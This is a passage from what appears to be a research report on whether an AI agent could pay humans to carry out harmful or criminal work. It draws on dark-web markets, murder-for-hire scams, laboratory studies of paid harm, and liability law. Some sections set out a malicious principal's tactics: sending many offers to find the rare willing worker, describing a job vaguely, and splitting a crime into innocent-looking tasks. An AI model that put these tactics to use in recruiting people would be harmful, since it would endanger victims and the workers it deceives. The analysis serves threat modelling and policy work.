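Another way is for one side to give the other a hostage, something it would hate to lose. This can be a cash deposit or compromising material, such as the videos that Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, made of himself paying bribes. In the photographer's example, when *d* is 0.7, the AI does $30 better by not paying. A hostage worth $30 to it would cancel that advantage.

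An AI has little it can put at risk to back its promises, since nobody can imprison it and it may have no public reputation to lose. If it needs secrecy, a worker could save its messages and threaten to send them to its owner or the police. But if the job was illegal, sending them would also incriminate her.

The person holding a hostage can also abuse it. Maruccia's *Kingpin of dark web-based drug marketplace "Incognito Market" sentenced to 30 years* describes a drug market that handled more than 640,000 transactions. In March 2024 its operator, Rui-Siang Lin, allegedly stole at least $1 million of users' money and closed the site. He then tried to extort more from buyers and sellers by threatening to publish data that had helped the market run.

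### How drug buyers came to trust strangers

Dark-web drug markets are probably the best test of whether anonymous strangers can keep illegal bargains. The first successful one, Silk Road, opened in February 2011. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) examined more than 24,400 items on sale there. Police closed the site in October 2013, and dozens of competitors opened afterwards.

Independent sellers offer drugs on these markets, and the market's operator holds each payment in escrow until the buyer confirms that the parcel has arrived. If the buyer and seller disagree, the operator decides who gets the money, much as a court would. The US Department of Justice's *Leading Dark Web Marketplace Creator and Operator Extradited* describes a man who allegedly did this for a market called Versus and also reviewed sellers' applications to join.

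Buyers also rate the sellers, and many markets require feedback for every order. Soska and Christin estimated sales by matching each piece of feedback with the item's price. They collected data from 35 markets and analysed 16 of them in detail. Sales were generally between $300,000 and $500,000 a day and peaked at $650,000. Their estimate for Silk Road 2.0 was close to the $200,000 to $250,000 a day implied by the monthly sales its administrator reported to an undercover agent in 2014.

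Sellers protected their ratings. Deleting an item would have erased its reviews, so when they wanted to stop selling it for a while, they left it listed at a price nobody would pay, sometimes millions of dollars. The top 1% of sellers made 51.5% of all sales by value, while about 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth. This may be partly because buyers preferred sellers they trusted, although the biggest sellers probably also had more drugs to sell.

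Traders without courts have other ways to deal with a cheat. Bergeron, Décary-Hétu and Ouellet (2021), who surveyed 49 online drug sellers about their conflicts, list negotiation, avoidance, ostracism and violence among the methods that earlier research found in criminal markets. Ostracism works online because a market can ban an account or leave it with terrible reviews. Violence is much harder when neither side knows where the other lives, and it isn't possible against an employer that is software.

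Drug markets therefore show that people will keep making illegal deals with strangers on a large scale. An AI that regularly bought a standard service, such as collecting parcels, could build a similar record of paying. But a drug buyer can inspect the goods on arrival, while the AI and anyone settling a dispute would often have only the worker's photographs as evidence.

### When the operator takes the money

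Escrow protects buyers and sellers from each other but not from the market's operator, who holds the money. Soska and Christin tracked 35 markets and marked 14 as closures in which the owners had stolen, or probably stolen, the money in escrow. The police seized only seven.

The relational-contract condition helps explain these thefts. Suppose a market handles $200,000 of sales a day, takes a 5% commission and holds each payment for 14 days. The operator earns $10,000 a day while holding $2.8 million of other people's money, which is 280 days' commission. If he expects the police to close the site within a few months, he gains more by taking the money now. The threat of arrest lowers the operator's *d* and so can make him more likely to steal.

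Operators have good reason to fear prison. In October 2026 an Illinois judge sentenced a co-creator of Empire Market to 40 years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Co-Creator of Dark Web Marketplace Sentenced to 40 Years in Federal Prison* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Dark Web Marketplace Co-Founder Gets 40 Years In Prison*, puts the market's size at $430 million.

Escrow payments can require the consent of any two of the buyer, seller and market operator, so that the operator can't take the money alone. Some markets claim to offer this. Evolution did too, but few people used the feature and it didn't work as intended. On 17 March 2015, Evolution's operators disappeared with the money in escrow, and its users had recovered almost none of it when Soska and Christin published their study.

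Buyers and sellers usually regained their confidence two to three months after a scam or police raid. When Silk Road 2.0 suffered a large theft in early 2014, its sales fell until April, but its competitors' sales didn't. Buyers seem to have blamed that market rather than given up on anonymous trade.

The trusted third party might also be working for the police. Undercover agents were among the people who set up Silk Road 2.0. An AI that used escrow to hide an illegal job would have to trust somebody it knew little better than it knew the worker.

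A computer program could hold the money instead. Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016) argued in *The Ring of Gyges* that criminals could use smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that pay automatically when a condition is met, to reward crimes without trusting an intermediary. But these programs have no direct access to information from outside the blockchain. The notes for Epicenter's *Authenticated Data Feeds and Criminal Smart Contracts*, an interview with Juels, describe bounties that would depend on such data, so a deal would be only as reliable as the evidence that the act occurred.

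### Murder-for-hire sites that never delivered

Websites offering contract killings use many of the same tools as the drug markets. *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) examined 24 of them, collected between August 2018 and September 2019. Eighteen asked for payment in advance, nine offered escrow, five offered proof that the job was done, and three mentioned refunds. One described its escrow as a safe with two keys, one kept by the customer. Many claimed military experience or links to organised crime.

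Roddy and Holt didn't test whether any of the sites delivered. They think the sites' language and prices are evidence against news reports that all such advertisements are fake. But the evidence is weak, because a scammer can easily copy the language and prices of a real business.

Investigators have found much stronger evidence of fraud. The best-known site operated under names including Besa Mafia and Camorra Hitman and typically charged $5,000 to $20,000, according to VICE's *The Alleged Scammers Behind the Most Notorious Murder-for-Hire Site Have Been Arrested*. Romanian police arrested five people and put the damage at about €500,000. Security analyst Chris Monteiro had broken into the first version of the site in 2016 and read its orders. Material he took from that site and a few similar ones identified 283 people who had paid, the NZ Herald reports.

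ROCU, a network of British police units that investigate organised crime, announced in January 2026 that another such site, Online Killers Marketplace, was also a scam with no genuine services. Police in Romania seized at least $600,000 in cryptocurrency and questioned two suspects. Antoniuk reports in *Romania probes two suspects over alleged hitman-for-hire website* that the site held customers' money until their transactions were complete, as an honest escrow service would. This didn't protect customers, because the sellers themselves held the money.

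The customers were serious, even though the service was fake. VICE reports that some of Besa Mafia's customers later killed their targets themselves. In *Kill List*, a talk about investigating the site, the journalist Miller says his team disclosed more than 175 orders, which led to 34 arrests and 28 convictions. So the customers risked prison as well as losing their money.

The documented murder-for-hire sites show that strangers will send thousands of dollars for a serious crime and that the recipients have little reason to commit it. These cases can't prove that every such site is fake, because a competent criminal business would try to avoid attention and Roddy and Holt's sample left out people who advertise in coded language.

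### Why reputation fails for a rare crime

A drug buyer can start with a small order and come back the next week if it is good, but someone who pays for a murder rarely wants to buy another. In the relational-contract condition, with the seller now the one tempted to cheat after being paid, the value *v* of the customer's later orders is therefore close to zero. Those orders can't outweigh the gain from keeping the money, however patient the seller is.

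Reputation depends on earlier customers warning or reassuring new ones, which here would mean admitting that they had arranged a murder or tried to. The few reviews that appear are therefore easy to fake and hard to check. Monteiro told the podcast Darknet Diaries that after he wrote an article calling all such sites scams, somebody using a Romanian internet address edited it to add that Besa Mafia was the exception.

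Sellers can't easily prove their past work either, because publishing evidence of a real killing would help the police, and a fraud can claim somebody else's crime. One of the sites in Roddy and Holt's study linked to news stories about unsolved killings, which anyone could have found online. If customers recognise a site as a scam, its owners can reopen it under another name.

An AI that wanted to pay a stranger for a rare and serious crime would face the same difficulty. It could build a reputation by paying promptly for hundreds of lawful errands, which might persuade a worker that it would pay again. But the worker would have no comparable record, since running lawful errands is weak evidence that somebody will commit a serious crime. Offering more money in advance would mainly increase the reward for disappearing with it.

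## How many people will harm others for money?

The murder-for-hire scams can't show how many people would harm a stranger for pay, because the sellers never meant to carry out the killings. Economists have studied the question in laboratories, with much smaller harms. Participants can trust a university to pay them and don't risk arrest, so someone who turns down the money probably has moral reasons.

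In the best-known experiment, Falk and Szech offered people in Bonn a choice between taking money and saving a mouse's life (*Morals and Markets*, 2013).

### Ten euros or a mouse

In the simplest version, each of 124 participants read that they had a healthy young mouse in their care, with about two years left to live. They then chose between two trivia quizzes, according to Econlib, which quotes the instructions in translation. Everyone got €20 for taking part. Quiz A paid nothing more, and the mouse lived. Quiz B paid another €10, and the experimenters had the mouse gassed. Participants saw a 30-second video about the gassing, so they knew what they were agreeing to, and 45.9% still chose Quiz B.

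Another 96 participants saw a list of sums from €2.50 to €50 and decided whether they would accept each one in return for the mouse's death. The experimenters then picked one of these decisions at random and carried it out. This gave participants a reason to answer honestly, because misstating the lowest sum they would accept could only lead to an outcome they liked less. At €10, about as many people accepted as in the first version. But 27.1% refused even €50, according to *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes the study. Falk and Szech speculated that these people may have been following a rule, such as Kant's principle that some things have a dignity no price can match.

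The mice were surplus laboratory animals, bred for studies that no longer needed them, and laboratories routinely kill such mice. So the experiment killed no mouse that would otherwise have lived, and it saved some that would have died. Deckers, Falk and colleagues explain in *Homo Moralis* (2021) that participants learned this only after choosing, so they had every reason to think that their decision would kill a healthy mouse.

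In two other versions, participants bargained with each other. Each seller started with a mouse, which died if the seller and a buyer agreed on a price. The seller then received the price, and the buyer received €20 minus the price. They bargained for ten rounds, and the experimenters picked one at random to count.

Falk and Szech classed sellers as willing if they accepted €10 or less in any round. When each seller faced a single buyer, 72.2% of the 36 sellers were willing. When nine sellers faced seven buyers, 75.9% of the 54 sellers were. But 22.2% of traders in the smaller market and 24.1% in the larger one held out and never made a deal.

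Sellers in the larger market also settled for less, about €5 on average according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), and the price fell as the rounds went on. Falk and Szech saw this as further evidence of moral decline. But with nine sellers and only seven buyers, at least two sellers went without a deal in each round, so all of them had a reason to undercut the others. Sutter and his co-authors found that supply and demand determined prices equally well whether or not a trade harmed anyone else. A falling price is therefore weak evidence that sellers' morals were changing, though a principal would benefit from the low price either way.

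### Who took the money?

Deckers and colleagues compared the decisions of 310 participants with their answers to a questionnaire. Men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to accept the mouse's death for €10 or less. People who scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to accept, as were religious people, vegetarians and people with siblings. But all the characteristics together explained only about 18% of the variation in decisions, so a principal who knew these facts about a stranger would still often misjudge whether that person would accept.

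The choice to kill a mouse seems to have measured something broader than fondness for animals. An earlier version of the paper, *Homo moralis* by Deckers, Falk and colleagues (2016), found that willingness to kill a mouse was more common among people with a manipulative, unemotional outlook and among those who were generally less considerate, while owning a pet made no significant difference. Several readers of Econlib's article objected that the experiment had little to do with morality, since people kill mice as pests every day, and some participants may well have seen it that way.

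Monthly income made no significant difference either, although one might expect €10 to tempt poorer people more. But almost all the participants were students, whose incomes may have been too similar to show an effect. The result doesn't show that people who can't pay their rent would be as hard to tempt as other people.

### Did bargaining change people's morals?

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann disputed this in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014), arguing that the version with the quizzes was the one that resembled a normal market. Shoppers usually face a fixed price and decide whether to pay it, as when they choose between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. They rarely spend three minutes haggling over a fixed sum. On this view, the experiment showed that people behave better in markets than in private negotiations.

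They also thought Falk and Szech should have counted dead mice. In the version with one buyer per seller, 47.7% of the mice died, almost the same as the 45.9% in the quiz version. Finally, they pointed out that several things had changed at once, because the bargainers shared responsibility with someone else, negotiated the price, and made ten decisions that each had only a 10% chance of counting.

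In *Institutions and morals* (2015), Falk and Szech replied that economists have long used this kind of auction to study markets. In the version with nine sellers, 70% of the mice that could have died did, significantly more than in the quiz version. Paying for one randomly chosen decision was unlikely to explain the difference, because they had also done that in the version with the list of prices and got nearly the same result as with the quizzes.

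They also argued that the similar death rates in the quiz and one-buyer versions were misleading. If 45.9% of people would accept €10 and a deal needs two such people, only about 21% of mice should have died (0.459 × 0.459), but 47.7% did. Breyer and Weimann had already objected to this calculation because the two sides can split the €20 unevenly. Someone who wants €14 can make a deal with someone who will take €6. The correct prediction therefore depends on the lowest amount each person would accept, and should be higher than 21%.

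An AI could hire workers through a job advertisement with a fixed fee, like most of those on RentAHuman. This is closest to the quizzes, because the worker sees one price and accepts or refuses it. The bargaining versions are more like a deal in which two people have to cooperate and divide the proceeds. Falk and Szech's results suggest that needing a second person's consent protects the victim less than one might expect.

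### The same offer ten times

Falk and Szech's quiz participants decided only once, while the bargainers had ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020), Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated the effect of bargaining from the effect of repetition by running bargaining and non-bargaining versions, each with either one round or ten. This time the victim was human. If participants took the money, at most 20 Swiss francs, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India.

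The pairs who bargained had three minutes to agree on how to divide 20 francs. In the other versions, one person in each pair decided whether to accept each possible division, and the partner could do nothing. The table shows the share of people willing to give up the patient's surgery for 10 francs or less. For the ten-round versions, it uses each person's lowest price.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
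|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The difference between the top left and bottom right of the table almost exactly matches Falk and Szech's main result. But repetition accounted for nearly all of the rise. Bargaining made no difference in a single round and no significant difference over ten. Bartling and colleagues concluded that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's supported the claim that markets erode moral values, although they did not rule out that markets might do so in other settings.

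Average willingness stayed about the same from the first round to the last, so repetition did not gradually wear people down. The increase came from people whose answers changed between rounds. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 would accept 10 francs or less in every round, 30 never would, and 27 would in some rounds but not others. The main measure used each person's lowest price, so it counted those 27 as willing even if they accepted in only one round.

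That can't be the whole explanation, because when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, about 57% were still willing, compared with 41% of people who decided once. Some people seem to have behaved better when they had only one decision to make. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good decision in one round may have made people feel entitled to a selfish one in another, which psychologists call moral licensing.

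This gives a principal some reason to ask again after a refusal. But the participants knew in advance that they would make ten decisions and that only one would count, so each lapse had only a one-in-ten chance of depriving a patient of the surgery, whereas a worker who accepts a real offer once does all of the harm. The participants also never faced a stranger who came back after they thought the matter was closed, which some people might find suspicious.

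Bartling and colleagues also asked 62 other students how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs instead of the donation. All but one expected most people to call it inappropriate, and about half expected them to call it very inappropriate. People in the main experiment therefore probably knew that others would disapprove, but many took the money anyway, without anyone having to persuade them that it was right.

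### Someone else would do it

In Falk and Szech's markets, each person could make only one deal per round, so a seller who refused could often save a mouse. In most real markets, however, another seller can make the deal instead. If a printer turns down an order for dishonest leaflets, the customer can go to the printer next door. The replacement excuse is the thought that refusing is pointless because someone else would do it anyway.

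Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman tested this excuse in *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020). Their markets had five buyers and five sellers, and each completed trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each person could trade one unit per period in one version and three in another. In a third, a single trader could supply or buy everything the market could absorb, so one person's refusal to trade would probably not save any donations.

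The researchers measured how many participants tried to make trades that would earn them almost nothing but still cancel a donation. The share was 16% when each person could trade one unit, 32% when they could trade three, and 83% when there was no practical limit. In that last version, the amount of trading was statistically indistinguishable from the amount expected from purely selfish people.

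This has two possible explanations. Without a limit, the few people who care least about the donations can do most of the trading. But ordinary people may also join in because they think the donations are lost anyway. To separate these explanations, Ziegler and colleagues ran a market only with people whose earlier choices had shown roughly average concern for the donations. The participants knew this about each other, and they traded just as much. In further versions, people traded more when they thought someone else was more likely to replace them. So the excuse that the donations would be lost anyway seems to explain most of the result, rather than a few callous traders.

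Traders rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but they were much more likely to trade when someone else could take their place. An AI that hires people for harmful work might therefore not need to convince them that the work is acceptable. It might be enough for them to see how many others are available. On RentAHuman, where postings attracted plenty of applicants, someone could reasonably assume that refusing a dubious job would not stop it from being done.

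Ziegler and colleagues found another effect that could strengthen the excuse over time. After trading in the less restricted markets, people underestimated how much the other participants cared about the donations, because they had seen everyone trading and inferred that nobody minded. If workers make the same mistake, those who see a job board full of dubious work will overestimate how ruthless its other users are.

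Unlike Bartling and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues also found that people behaved somewhat worse in a market with one unit per person than when they decided alone, even with the same number of repetitions. The results may differ because Ziegler and colleagues compared the market with a different choice. In their study, people who decided alone weighed a donation against money for themselves. In the leprosy experiment, a person who refused the money usually deprived a partner of some too, which may have made accepting it feel more generous.

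According to a summary by Ziegler and colleagues, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) found that people do not use the replacement excuse when a social norm classifies the selfish act as immoral. This seems to conflict with the vaccine markets, where people called the trades inappropriate and made them anyway. The norm against cancelling a €1.50 donation may have been too weak to stop them. If so, the excuse would be less useful to a principal hiring people to hurt someone than to one hiring them to write fake reviews.

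The excuse also works only if other people could do the job. A pharmacist who has the only key to the medicine store knows that nothing will go missing if she refuses.

### Preferring not to know

People can also excuse themselves by making their part in the harm unclear. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which almost a third of participants paid to make it less clear whether their choice had decided a morally questionable outcome. Paying left them with less money, so it makes sense only if they wanted to feel less responsible.

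In experiments that began with Dana, Weber and Kuang in 2007, people who divided money between themselves and somebody else behaved more selfishly when the link between their choice and the other person's loss was less clear. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Grossman found in 2014 that this still happened when people had to take an active step to stay ignorant of how their choice affected the other person. Serra-Garcia and Szech later found that messages about social norms did not change how much people wanted to avoid such information.

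A hired person who asks no questions may therefore prefer not to know what the job is for. Someone who would refuse to help cheat a pensioner might agree to phone her and confirm her address without asking why. A principal could therefore pay less by describing the job vaguely than by describing it frankly, even if the worker suspects that something is wrong. But the experiments involved small sums that participants could keep without breaking the law, and a courier who fears prison has a much stronger reason to ask what is in the parcel.

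### What laboratories leave out

All these experiments offered small payments. The most anyone could get was €50 for the mouse and 20 francs for the leprosy patient's surgery. Some of the 27.1% who refused €50 would probably have accepted €5,000, but others may have refused any amount. The experiment can't distinguish the two groups, so it doesn't show how many people would refuse at any price.

The harms were limited too. The University of Bonn gave the mouse study ethical approval, and the mice would have died without the study. No committee would let researchers pay participants to seriously injure someone. In the leprosy and vaccine experiments, participants withheld help that the experimenters had offered to pay for. Many people consider this less serious than causing an injury, even if the victim ends up equally badly off. This difference matters because much of what a malicious principal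 might want done would require causing harm directly.

The participants did not do the killing themselves either. Breyer and Weimann objected to the phrase "willing to kill a mouse" because people only agreed to let somebody else do it. A hired person would often have to do the harm themselves, and might find that harder.

University approval can also make an act seem more acceptable. Econlib notes that the researchers themselves evidently thought it permissible to have mice killed for science. Participants may have assumed that the university would not let them do anything truly wrong. A response in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, also titled *Morals and Markets*, warns that the experimenters may have influenced people's choices. People would not trust an anonymous AI with a cryptocurrency wallet in this way, so it would have to pay them more or tell them a reassuring story.

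Laboratory participants also need almost no extra pay to cover the risk of being cheated, sued or imprisoned, so the same people would usually demand more for an equally harmful job from an unknown employer. But some participants may have refused the money because researchers could see their choices, and they might accept it at home, where nobody was watching. The experiments don't show which of these opposing biases is larger.

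### Finding the willing few

A principal who can choose among many workers needs agreement only from the most willing, not from the average worker. Suppose a restaurant owner wants one fake review attacking a rival, and ten writers would each normally charge £20 for a piece of that length. One of them doesn't mind the dishonesty, seven want between £5 and £150 extra to overcome their dislike of it, and two would refuse any sum. The owner can offer £20 and hire the writer who doesn't mind.

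If he needs three writers and pays them all the same, he has to satisfy the third most willing. Suppose the second wants £5 extra and the third wants £10. He then has to offer £30 each, £10 more than for honest work. The more writers he needs, the further he has to go up the list, and no premium will win over the last two.

Some experimental evidence supports this pattern. Ziegler and colleagues report that Schneider, Brun and Weber (2020) found that morally questionable tasks came to pay a wage premium, and that people sorted themselves between those tasks and others. A principal who posts a job therefore doesn't need a personality test to find people who care less, because much of the selection happens when willing people apply and others look for different work.

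The premium can still protect potential victims, because it makes harmful work more expensive than honest work. But Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that it could shrink when workers are easy to replace. In their least restricted market, most people were prepared to cancel a donation for almost nothing. A principal may not need the least scrupulous people when the harm is minor and workers are plentiful, but finding them becomes much more important when the harm is serious and most people refuse.

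If a share *q* of people would accept an offer, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people accepts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

In the one-round version, 41.2% of participants gave up the leprosy surgery. If people accepted a principal's offer at that rate, six offers would give a better than 95% chance of finding someone who accepts. If only one person in 100 would accept, the principal would need 299 offers, which an AI could send in minutes. So a principal who can keep asking can probably find someone willing to do even an act that 99% of people would refuse.

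Anyone who receives an offer might also report it. Suppose that out of every 100 people, one accepts, two report the offer to the police or the platform, and the rest ignore it. The principal then has a one-in-three chance of hiring someone before anyone reports it. To hire 20 such people, it would need to make about 2,000 offers on average, which would lead to about 40 reports. An anonymous principal might survive a few reports by changing its name, but 40 would give investigators far more to compare.

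People who are willing to harm a stranger for money may also be more willing to cheat the principal that hires them. In the mouse experiment, willingness to accept the mouse's death was linked to a manipulative outlook. None of the experiments tested whether such people cheat their employers, since participants could not take the money and then fail to deliver. A principal that selects for dishonesty may still have to spend more on checking the work.

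A large pool of workers doesn't help when the act requires a particular person. A company that wants approval for an unsafe lift needs the inspector responsible for that building and can't use a more willing one instead. It has to offer him enough money to agree, and he may refuse any amount.

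## Can harmful projects be split into jobs that look innocent?

A principal who can't find anyone willing to do something harmful might instead divide it into jobs that each look harmless. The friends who planned the secret birthday party divided up the work in this way, though with good intentions. The taxi driver took their guest to the restaurant without knowing about the party, and a baker could have made the cake without knowing about the taxi. The driver would probably have taken her there even if the friends had secretly been planning to rob her.

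Splitting a project this way could help a principal a lot, since unwitting workers charge only for the job they can see and have no reason to report the offer. But it works only if people ask few questions about paid work and the pieces fit together even though no worker understands the whole project.

### A cent to run an unknown program

Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, tested how much they would have to pay strangers to run an unknown program. In September 2010 they offered workers on Mechanical Turk the chance to "get paid to do nothing". The workers had to download a program and leave it running for an hour. The program only ran a timer and reported some facts about the computer, such as which other programs were open. But it could just as easily have given control of the computer to criminals, who use large networks of such computers to send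 spam and attack websites.

The researchers posted the job once a week for five weeks and raised the pay each time:

| Pay | People who viewed the job | Share who ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 43% |

Afterwards, 513 people who had done the job answered a survey. About 70% understood that running unknown programs from Mechanical Turk was dangerous, although they had all just run one. People paid 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger at 2.92 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.43 among those paid less. Christin and colleagues concluded that the higher pay had tempted more cautious people to take part. The higher pay may also have made the job look riskier, as it did in Cryder and colleagues' experiments.

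Half of the downloads were of a version that made newer editions of Windows warn the user that the program required full access to the computer. The warning made no detectable difference. Only 17 of the 965 people who ran the program are known to have used a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can limit the damage a program does, and some of them may have used it only to run Windows software on a Mac.

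A consent form told the workers that they were joining a research study. This probably reassured some of them, although anyone could have written the form and no university website mentioned the project. The percentages also come from 2010 and may not hold for today's workers and computers. Still, hundreds of people ran the program even though nobody had told them what it did. A principal may not always need a cover story when the work is this easy.

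### Fake accounts by the thousand

People were selling parts of dishonest projects on freelance websites long before AI agents began hiring there. The study *Dirty Jobs*, by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, collected 842,199 jobs posted on Freelancer.com between February 2004 and April 2011. The researchers read a random sample of 2,000 and classed 29.2% as work that abused an online service, 65.4% as legitimate and 5.4% as unclear.

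The study's definition of abuse is broad. The largest group, about a tenth of the sample, asked for articles meant to raise a website's search ranking. Other buyers wanted e-mail accounts in bulk, advertisements posted repeatedly, or friends and followers on social networks. Many of these jobs probably broke a website's rules rather than the criminal law.

Motoyama and colleagues describe each kind of job as a building block in a larger advertising business. One worker could open the accounts, another could write the text and a third could post it, without any of them knowing what the buyer was selling. But few of these workers can have been completely innocent, since someone who gets an order for a thousand email accounts can guess that they aren't for personal use.

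Suspect jobs, including bulk account creation, made up a smaller share of RentAHuman's postings in February 2026 than of the postings in the 2011 study. But the two studies defined abuse differently and examined very different websites, so this doesn't show that abuse has become less common.

### The prank show

Neither study documented a worker unknowingly taking part in a serious crime. The best-known claim that this has happened concerns the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died on 13 February 2017 after an attacker smeared VX, a nerve agent, on his face at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. Police arrested Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam. According to DW, both women said they were working for pay on what they thought was a prank for a reality TV show.

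Siti later told the South China Morning Post that she had left school at 12 and was working as a hotel masseuse when a taxi driver mentioned a Japanese client who needed someone for a reality show. The client called himself James and claimed to make hidden-camera videos for YouTube, but he was a North Korean agent named Ri Ji-u. He paid her 400 ringgit, about $95, to smear lotion on three strangers in a shopping mall. She normally earned 20 ringgit per massage. Malaysiakini's *Siti Aisyah paid RM400 to play YouTube 'pranks' before Jong-nam death* reports that the 400 ringgit figure also came up at her trial.

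She repeated the prank over the next few weeks, including in Cambodia, where she earned nearly $600 for two performances. She also performed it at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 3, 7 and 11 February. She told police that she got $100 to $200 per prank there, according to The Sun's *Jong-Nam case*. The Star (2018) gives a total of $550, and the two reports could both be right if she did several pranks. The pay was generous for putting oil on a stranger's face, though very low for a murder.

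When Siti raised doubts about the work, James told her it was for a big Japanese company and that such shows were very popular in Japan. He also promised to take her to America. Another agent gave her a $200 bonus two days before the killing. She told the newspaper that she hadn't really believed she would be famous and was "thinking only about the money". Money was clearly a large part of the appeal, but the agents also needed a believable story and weeks of harmless pranks to support it.

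She says that on the day, her handler described the target as an arrogant boss in his company who might get angry, which gave her a reason to leave quickly. By her account, Doan reached Kim first, and she herself froze and then ran away. Her lawyer, Gooi Soon Seng, said the agents took no steps to protect the women from the poison and didn't care whether they survived.

### What the court left undecided

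*The Two Women Accused of Assassinating Kim Jong-nam Return to Scene* (Detrick, 2017) reports that prosecutors argued the women's behaviour showed they knew they had poison on their hands. In August 2018 the judge said the prank defence had not persuaded him. He thought the evidence was enough to infer a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and four North Korean suspects, according to Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018). He ordered the women to present their defence, so this was not a verdict.

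In March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Siti without giving a reason, and the judge released her without acquitting her (Euronews, 2019). Indonesia's government had lobbied repeatedly for her release, according to the Associated Press. The next month prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Doan too, and she pleaded guilty to "causing injury". She left prison in May. She is the only person convicted over the killing, according to the South China Morning Post. The four North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the morning Kim died.

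According to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*, the evidence was weaker against Siti than against Doan, who was seen in surveillance images washing her hands after the attack. But Gooi said that both women washed only because their hands were oily. A woman would have washed her hands whether she knew about the poison or thought the liquid was baby oil.

The court therefore never settled what either woman knew. If they were telling the truth, the case shows that an unwitting person can carry out the final act of a murder. But even by Siti's account, North Korean agents tracked Kim, supplied the liquid and pointed him out at the airport, so whoever ordered the killing still needed several accomplices who knew the plan.

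### Guilt follows knowledge

If the women's account was true, they were what English law calls innocent agents, people whom someone else uses to commit a crime without their knowledge. "Agent" here has nothing to do with software. Krook explains the doctrine with the case of Saunders and Archer, in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

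A hired person's guilt therefore depends mainly on what they know. Krook quotes a 1950 judgment that someone who assists a crime must at least know "the essential matters which constitute the principal offence" to be guilty. A driver who knows he is taking a gang to a robbery can be guilty without knowing how they plan to open the safe.

Deliberately avoiding the truth may not protect the driver either. Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and makes a point of not asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance. People in laboratory experiments often preferred not to know whom their choices would hurt, but the law may treat a driver who chooses not to know what is in a parcel as if he had looked inside.

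### When the planner is an AI

The doctrine puts the blame on whoever planned the crime, but it can't blame an AI agent, because the law treats AI as property, which can't have criminal intent. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has hired people to run an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may not have known about it, so it is possible that nobody would be guilty.

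Krook works through five scenarios and asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on facts such as what the person knew, and nine are no. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario. There is also no gap when the developer is innocent but the user who ordered the crime goes to prison.

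In one scenario the user is anonymous, so the worker may be the only person the police can identify. Krook warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible. Something similar happened in Malaysia, where the two women spent about two years in custody while the suspected organisers were out of reach.

To close the gap, Krook would make more people responsible. One model is the British law that makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper wasn't careless. Users would similarly be liable for the commonly known risks of their AI agents. Krook would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards.

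Developers would be strictly liable for harm to whole societies or their infrastructure, whether or not they intended it or were careless. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, so prosecutors wouldn't need to find one guilty employee. Krook rejects punishing the AI agents themselves, partly because a user could start another copy.

He also expects courts to develop a duty for workers to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents. If an AI agent asked a worker to accept a huge transfer of money, for example, the worker would have to make enquiries first. Krook would go further and make workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

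These rules would encourage workers to ask more questions, which would make it harder to hide a project's purpose. But they would put more of the risk on the people with the least information. Even a careful courier can't see inside a sealed box, and strict liability could punish him for something the innocent agent doctrine now excuses. The rules for users wouldn't help with an AI that has no owner, so only its developer and the workers could be held responsible for the crime.

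### Jobs that give the plan away

Some jobs reveal their purpose no matter how small they are. A baker who writes "Happy 40th, Anna" on a cake knows it is for a birthday. In a harmful project, the most revealing job is often the one that directly affects the victim. The North Korean agents lied about that job and did others themselves. An AI without a body would have to find a convincing lie for every revealing physical job, or hire someone who knew the truth.

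Work that needs skilled judgement is also hard to separate from its purpose. An engineer, for example, can't design a bridge without knowing what will cross it. Expertise also helps people spot a false explanation. The abuse work on Freelancer.com fits this pattern, since Motoyama and colleagues found that it needed little skill beyond some English and basic knowledge of the internet.

A principal can sometimes avoid the problem by giving instructions so complete that the worker has no decisions to make. The principal then has to do the expert thinking, which human organisers often can't do but an AI with the right expertise might.

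The law requires some suppliers to ask questions. A pharmacist asks for a prescription, and a bank asks who owns a company. Dividing a project among more people doesn't avoid these questions, and each false answer leaves a record that investigators can compare with others. But the shell-company experiments showed that many firms don't ask the questions they should.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

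Workers who don't understand a project can't correct errors in it, so the principal has to catch every one. For example, if the friends move the party from Friday to Thursday, a baker who knows about the party will ask whether they need the cake a day earlier, but one who knows only about the cake will deliver it on Friday.

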